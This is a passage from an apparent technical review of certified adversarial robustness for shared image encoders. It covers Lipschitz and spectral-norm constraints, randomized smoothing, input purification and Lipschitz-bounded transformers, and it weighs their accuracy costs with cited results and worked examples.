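Two theoretical papers support adversarial pre-training for encoders that clients will adapt. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) analyses a simplified model in which a few hidden features generate each input. In this model, an encoder can be optimal for the clean pre-training loss and still leave the client's readout vulnerable to attack. Adversarial pre-training can produce neurons that each respond to a single hidden feature, and a readout trained only on clean data then inherits the encoder's robustness. According to *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (2024), adversarial training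 on diverse tasks also helps make a classifier robust on a new task with little data.

### Cleaning the picture before it reaches the encoder

A client can also leave the encoder unchanged and alter its input instead. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, put an auto-encoder in front of a large frozen image model. The auto-encoder compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. They train it, without using the large model, to reconstruct clean pictures and to compress an attacked picture to almost the same code as the original. They then train a new readout on the large model's features.

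On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a ten-step attack rose from 2.8% to 48.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.6% to 79.3%. Fine-tuning the large model with small low-rank updates, without the auto-encoder, gave only 3.9% accuracy under attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose much less, from 8.4% to 22.2%, but clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points.

These figures are upper estimates too. A twenty-step attack left 40.3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified, while AutoAttack, a set of attacks that is normally stronger, left 66.1%. AutoAttack therefore probably did not work properly on this system, and the true figure is unlikely to be above 40%.

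Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the loss under attack, but it depends on the Lipschitz constant of everything after the compressed code. In their system, that includes the large model, a transformer with no known useful constant. The idea could yield a certificate with a spectrally regularized encoder. If the auto-encoder and encoder had Lipschitz constants P and L, the certified radius would be R_F / (P · L). An auto-encoder with P below 1 could therefore enlarge the radius, as long as it did not reduce R_F by as large a factor.

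### Reusing earlier verification results

Randomized smoothing certification also has to be repeated after fine-tuning, because every vote comes from the new weights. In *Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness*, Li, Chen and colleagues try to save some of this work by updating only a small share of the weights. They keep each layer's outputs from the earlier verification and compute only what the changed weights add to them.

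They pre-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 without labels and then fine-tuned it to classify the same pictures. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 60.4% for a network trained without pre-training. The table shows the results when they updated whole channels:

| Weights updated | Certified accuracy | With extra regularization | Verification time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53.4% | 57.0% | 92.1% |
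| 8% | 57.6% | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| 64% | 60.3% | 61.6% | 15.8% |
| 100% | 61.2% | 62.2% | 0% |

The extra regularization has two parts. The program can change which weights it updates during training, and a penalty called DiffStab discourages changes in the range of values each neuron can take under perturbation. When all the weights are free to change, the first part has no effect, so the gain from 61.2% to 62.2% must come from DiffStab or from chance.

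DiffStab seems to have helped during fine-tuning, although regularization usually hurt in the tests by Yang and colleagues. DiffStab keeps the network close to its pre-trained state, while a spectral-norm penalty pushes it towards smaller norms wherever it started. This difference fits the suspicion that the spectral penalties did harm by moving the encoder too far, but the two studies also differ in their networks, tasks and measures of robustness.

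Updating only a few weights can still break a spectral-norm bound. Changing a single weight by 5 is an update with a spectral norm of 5, so a client who relies on L needs a limit on the size of the updates as well as their number.

The time-saving shortcut may be incorrect. When fine-tuning changes an early layer, the next layer receives a different input, so even its original weights produce a different output. As published, the shortcut adds only the contribution of the changes to the weights to the stored result. Suppose two linear layers each multiply by 1, and fine-tuning raises both factors to 1.1. For an input of 1, the true output is 1.21, but the shortcut gives 1 + 0.1 · 1.1 = 1.11. If the software works as described, the certificate applies to a slightly different network from the one the client deploys.

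Li and colleagues state that their method requires the same inputs in pre-training and in the new task. The company could therefore reuse its stored results only for pictures it had already verified, which would not include the carmaker's photographs of traffic signs.

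## The cost in accuracy

The effect of spectral-norm limits on clean accuracy has varied widely. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty raised accuracy when they trained in large batches, and the penalised encoders of Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan lost at most about 2% on new tasks. But the largest LipNeXt, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design, classifies only 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly, while ordinary image networks can exceed 80%. A limit can reduce accuracy in several ways, some of them avoidable.

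### How far apart the classes can be

Suppose an encoder maps a single number x to a single feature, and the closest members of two classes are at x = 0 and x = 0.2. The features of these two members can differ by at most 0.2 if L = 1 and by at most 1.0 if L = 5.

The smaller gap does not necessarily cause mistakes. Suppose both encoders separate two classes as far as their Lipschitz bounds of 1 and 5 allow, and the client's readout puts its boundary halfway between the classes. R_F is then 0.1 for the first encoder and 0.5 for the second. Dividing each by its encoder's bound gives a certified radius of 0.1 for both. The two classifiers make identical predictions, but for the right class to lead by 5 points, the first readout needs a weight of 50 and the second a weight of 10.

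The larger weight restores the scores, but it also magnifies any other disturbance to the features. Suppose a third input at x = 0.4 has the same label as the one at 0, so that the middle input is alone in its class, and the classifier is smoothed with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the default in REaaS. With L = 1, only 16% of the noisy copies of the middle feature stay between the two boundaries, so its class loses the vote. With L = 5, 68% stay and it wins. Noise of a fixed size therefore puts small features at a disadvantage, though a client could also reach 68% with L = 1 by lowering the noise to 0.1.

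Rounding can do the same. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. If both encoders add an offset of 100 to their feature, the first encoder's values, 100 and 100.2, both round to 100 and no readout can separate them, while the second encoder's values, 100 and 101, stay distinct. Without the offset, the first encoder's values would also stay distinct, because floating-point numbers are closer together near zero.

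Small features also slow the client's training. A gradient step changes a readout weight in proportion to its feature, and that change is multiplied by the feature again when the score is computed. If the features are five times smaller, the score moves 25 times more slowly. Qu and colleagues trained every downstream classifier for 25 epochs at the same learning rate, so a classifier on small features may have stopped short of its best accuracy. Their classifiers have hidden layers, which makes the exact slowdown harder to predict.

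### Useful directions that the bound counts as harmful

A penalty on the norm product can shrink the difference between the encoder's outputs for two inputs without making the encoder more stable. If the first layer has the matrix diag(2, 1) and the second has diag(0.5, 1), together they return every vector unchanged. The encoder's Lipschitz constant is therefore already 1, but the norm product is 2.

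To lower the product to 1, training might reduce the 2 in the first layer to 1. The encoder then halves the first coordinate and keeps the second, and its Lipschitz constant is still 1. Classes that differ only in the first coordinate are now half as far apart. Their certified radius, computed from the norm product, does not change because R_F and the bound have both halved, so the client gets a weaker feature with no increase in certified radius.

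*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) penalises the Lipschitz constant only along directions in which the classifier is vulnerable. It uses a bound, LipLT, that is provably better than the norm product, but it still relies on global constants, which can be conservative. It also needs a separate bound for each pair of classes, so training takes a lot of computation for deep networks or many classes. A company that pre-trains without labels has no class pairs to bound.

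### Signal lost through depth

If a small difference between two images is spread evenly over a layer and ReLU sets half the layer's neurons to zero, the difference shrinks by a factor of √2. After ten such layers with orthogonal weights, it is 32 times smaller. The gradient travels back through the same neurons and shrinks just as much, so the early layers learn slowly. An ordinary network can make up for this shrinkage with larger weights, but a spectral-norm limit prevents that.

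The absolute value |x| is a simple example of the problem. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and the second adds the two results. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2, although |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 turns the output into |x|/2. A network that applied this scaled function ten times in a row would have a slope of about 0.001.

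Brau and colleagues report a general version of this result, by Anil and co-authors, that norm-constrained stacks of ReLU layers cannot represent the absolute value while preserving the gradient's length. The MinMax activation, which sorts pairs of values, makes this possible with two layers of norm 1. The first layer computes (x, −x)/√2, MinMax sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2 to return |x|.

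Sorting doesn't help when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. Luo and colleagues prove that such a layer can have a norm of exactly 1 and still erase every difference in its kernel, the set of directions it maps to zero. The last layer of the REaaS encoder turns 2,048 numbers into 256, so it maps at least 1,792 independent directions to zero. An unconstrained encoder also loses directions this way, but it can stretch the differences that remain.

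### Distinctions that pre-training ignores

MoCo pre-training trains an encoder to give an image and its recoloured copy similar features. But a carmaker that builds a classifier on that encoder may need colour to tell two road signs apart. MoCo alone can therefore weaken a distinction that a later task needs, and a spectral-norm penalty can weaken it further.

Suppose one layer stretches differences in colour by 3 and differences in shape by 2, and the pre-training loss depends only on shape. The spectral-norm penalty acts on the largest stretch, which is colour, and the loss does not counteract it, so colour falls from 3 to 2. After that, the penalty reduces whichever of the two is larger, while the loss keeps shape from shrinking much, so colour ends at about the same level as shape. Weight decay, by contrast, would keep shrinking colour towards zero. This simple case suggests that a spectral-norm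 penalty stops a layer from stretching the features the loss ignores more than the features it depends on, but does not remove the ignored features. A network with many layers may behave differently.

The REaaS results give no sign that the penalty removed information needed for tasks unlike the pre-training data. Although the encoder was pre-trained on general photographs, the certified radii were larger for house numbers than for animals and vehicles. This evidence is indirect because a certified radius depends on both accuracy and stability.

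### The trade-off in λ

Qu and colleagues varied λ, the weight of their penalty, for an encoder pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet and a classifier for CIFAR10. They plot the results as curves without listing the accuracies. With a smaller λ, the classifier is more accurate on unperturbed images, but its certified accuracy drops more steeply as the radius grows. As λ increases, the average certified radius (ACR) first rises and then falls.

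Two points on the CROWN curve were reported earlier, an ACR of 0.012 without the penalty and one of 0.138 at the default λ. With smoothing at a noise level of 0.5, the ACR at the default λ is 0.153.

The curve rises and falls because ACR is the product of clean accuracy and the mean radius among correctly classified pictures. In an invented example, a weak penalty gives 80% accuracy and a mean radius of 0.05, for an ACR of 0.04. A stronger penalty gives 60% and 0.25, for an ACR of 0.15. An even stronger one gives 30% and 0.3, so the ACR drops to 0.09 even though the mean radius is the largest of the three. The mean radius can also fall once the penalty shrinks the distances between classes faster than it shrinks L.

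With smoothing, part of the decline may come from the noise. A larger λ tends to shrink the features, so noise fixed at 0.5 becomes larger relative to them. Even at the default λ, 0.5 was not the best noise level, since another gave an ACR of 0.171.

The company has to choose λ before it knows its clients. A value that maximises ACR on CIFAR10 lowers clean accuracy, and a client who is not worried about attacks would prefer the higher accuracy. The company could train several encoders with different penalties and let each client choose. It is unknown whether the best λ differs much between tasks, because the experiment covers only one pair of datasets.

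### What Lipschitz networks can represent

Researchers disagree about whether a small Lipschitz constant necessarily reduces accuracy. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, accept that a Lipschitz constant may make robust networks possible, but argue that the methods then used to compute it had theoretical and practical limitations. They warn of "some representational limitations" that might keep Lipschitz-based approaches from solving harder problems. The ReLU network for |x| illustrates such a limitation, because its norm product is twice its true Lipschitz constant.

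Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, reject the belief that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 are worse classifiers. Leaving aside attention, which they do not consider here, any ordinary network has some finite constant L. Dividing its scores by L gives a network with a constant of 1 that predicts the same label for every picture, with the same accuracy and robustness. They prove more generally that a function with a constant of 1 can have a decision boundary of almost any shape, and they fitted one to a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve. They also trained a network with a constant of 1 on CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels until it had memorised 99.96% of them.

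In regression, however, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't fit a target that changes five times as fast as its input, and the output can't be rescaled afterwards if its value has to be right.

The rescaling argument shows only that a client can keep its accuracy if it requires no extra robustness. It can have both only if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose every picture of one class is more than ε from every picture of the other. For a picture x, let f(x) be half the difference between its distance to the second class and its distance to the first. Each distance changes by at most 1 per unit moved, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. It classifies every picture correctly, with a certified radius of at least ε/2.

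Real image classes seem to be separated. Béthune and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Yao-Yuan Yang and co-authors, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, as evidence of this in datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that robustness and accuracy are not inherently in conflict. However, a finite dataset can show only that the images in it are separated, and a new image might fall between classes.

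These claims are about which classifiers exist and give no method for finding one. Computing the function f above requires the distance from x to every possible picture of each class. If one uses only the training pictures, f becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels, which does poorly on new photographs. Huster and colleagues also wrote about what is possible, but they assumed a particular way of computing the constant. Both sides can therefore be right, because a ReLU network under a norm-product limit may be unable to represent a function that another network with the same true constant can.

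How far the positive results extend is still partly open. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and co-authors proved that networks with sorting activations can approximate any Lipschitz function, but not under the Euclidean distance that most certificates use. A newer theorem by Murari and co-authors covers residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Both results apply only to functions with a single output, and an encoder has hundreds.

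A shared encoder can also have a Lipschitz constant of 1 without losing information. An encoder that returned each picture unchanged would preserve every distinction, but its clients would have to do all the classification themselves. The hard part is arranging the classes so that a small classifier can separate them, for tasks the company does not know yet.

### The temperature of the loss

What training achieves depends heavily on the loss. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, Béthune and colleagues write the usual cross-entropy loss as

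log(1 + e^(−τ · y · f(x))),

where f(x) is the network's score and the temperature τ multiplies it. Most software sets τ to 1. An ordinary network can make this loss as small as it likes by increasing its scores, but a network with a constant of 1 cannot.

For example, suppose one training picture with label 1 is at x = 0 and nine with label −1 are at x = 0.2. A Lipschitz constant of 1 means that the two scores can differ by at most 0.2. With τ = 1, the loss is lowest when the scores are about −2.02 and −2.22. Both are negative, so the classifier gets the single picture wrong and has an accuracy of 90%. With τ = 50, the best scores are about 0.08 and −0.12, and the classifier gets all ten pictures right. It starts to get the single picture right when τ rises above about 14. The same network can represent both solutions, so the difference in accuracy comes only from the loss.

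Béthune and colleagues blame the default temperature for part of the poor accuracy that earlier papers reported. After adjusting the temperature, or the equivalent setting of another loss, they reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their convolutional network had only 0.4 million parameters, a Lipschitz constant of 1, and no residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. Raising clean accuracy in this way lowers robustness. As the temperature τ approaches 0, training maximises the average certificate, and accuracy may have almost no influence on the result. They prove that such a classifier can do hardly better than chance even on classes that do not overlap.

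A high temperature τ also requires more data. Béthune and colleagues trained on between 2% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and found that the gap between training and validation accuracy closed more slowly when τ was larger. An ordinary network behaves like one trained in the limit of very large τ. In one of their handwritten-digit tests, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. A norm limit could have prevented that growth with little or no loss of accuracy.

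Newer losses include an explicit margin. Brau and colleagues describe one that subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. For a network with a constant of 1 and a target radius of 36/255, the usual offset is √2 · 36/255, or about 0.2. The loss then treats an image whose correct class leads by 0.3 as if it led by 0.1, so training keeps widening the gap. The loss also has a temperature, but it divides the scores, so raising it improves certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy, the opposite of raising τ.

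Two refinements avoid widening margins unnecessarily. EMMA adapts the offset for each image to the wrong class that is closest to being predicted. The BRONet loss puts less weight on an image once its margin is well above the target. Because all these methods need labels, a client can use them to train its own classifier, but a company that pre-trains with MoCo can't, since it has no class margins to widen.

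### More data and larger networks

Adding training images helps networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant more reliably than changing the loss does. Brau and colleagues report that images generated by diffusion models raised certified accuracy by up to 8%. They also cite Prach and Lampert, who found on CIFAR-10 that each doubling of the training set added about 5%. If that trend held, four such gains would require sixteen times as much data.

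The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that Brau and colleagues list used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack, without certificates. Its developers estimated that reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. A company that pre-trains without labels can collect images cheaply, but nobody has shown that the gains for classifiers trained with labels carry over to a shared encoder.

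Larger networks are a less certain remedy. Béthune and colleagues argue that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can be any size without risking overfitting, provided that it makes a decision only when its margin exceeds some m. They base this on an upper bound on the number of training images needed, which does not depend on the network's size. But the bound grows as (3/m)ⁿ, where n is the number of pixel values in an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so halving m multiplies the bound by about 10⁹²⁵. The bound is therefore too large to rule out overfitting on any real dataset, and the larger LipNeXt did seem to overfit CIFAR-10.

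### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how accuracy changes with the size of the Lipschitz bound. They started with small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. One network, trained with the common optimiser AdamW and weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. A second, trained with Muon and a limit on its weight norms, had a bound of 15.2. Both classified about 45% of clean pictures correctly, and the second stayed accurate under larger attacks. These bounds use the root mean square of inputs and outputs. With 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the Euclidean equivalents are about 435 and 0.87. The 500-fold reduction did not lower accuracy here, although 45% is a low accuracy to match.

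The study used a spectral soft cap, which reduces large singular values and barely changes small ones. It subtracts αs³ from each singular value s, then adds α times the cube of the result. With α = 0.05, a value of 2 drops by 10%, a value of 1 by 0.7% and a value of 0.5 by 0.05%. In the study's tests, the soft cap was only as good as spectral normalisation or slightly better, even though spectral normalisation shrinks all singular values by the same factor and so should lose more information. On CIFAR-10, only these two methods and a sharper version of the cap came within 1% of the baseline's accuracy.

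For transformers, Newhouse and colleagues removed or changed every part that has no finite Lipschitz constant. They removed layer normalisation and divided the attention scores by the dimension d instead of its square root. They also changed the residual connection from x + φ(x) to a weighted average of x and φ(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 when φ does. A three-layer transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger standard network, but they caution that the standard network may not have been well tuned.

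The cost was far higher on internet text, with transformers of 145 million parameters. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens (words or parts of words) that the network predicts correctly:

| Limit on weight norms | Method | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spectral normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
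| 8 | soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 8 | spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16 | spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| none (standard network) | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

With a bound of 10, the network loses almost half of its accuracy. It needs a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text to match the standard network. Any certified radius computed from that bound would be effectively zero.

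The bound grows this fast because the weighted average keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1 only if each block has a constant of at most 1. If a block's two weight matrices each have a spectral norm of 16, the block can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of up to 256. With twelve layers and a weight of one twelfth on φ(x), each such block could still multiply the bound by about 22, and all twelve together by about 10¹⁶. Attention can raise the bound much further, because its own bound also grows with the size of the activations.

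Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the bounds are loose, because the largest activation they saw with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was only 160. This is weak evidence, since small outputs do not imply a small Lipschitz constant. For example, sin(1000x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. The true constant could be far below 10²⁶⁴ and still be too large for a useful certificate.

When Newhouse and colleagues removed the limits on the modified network's weights, it diverged during training, so the limits made training stable without the usual normalisation layers. They chose the limits by trial and error. They think a smaller bound at full accuracy may require a different architecture, or a method that does not depend on a global constant.
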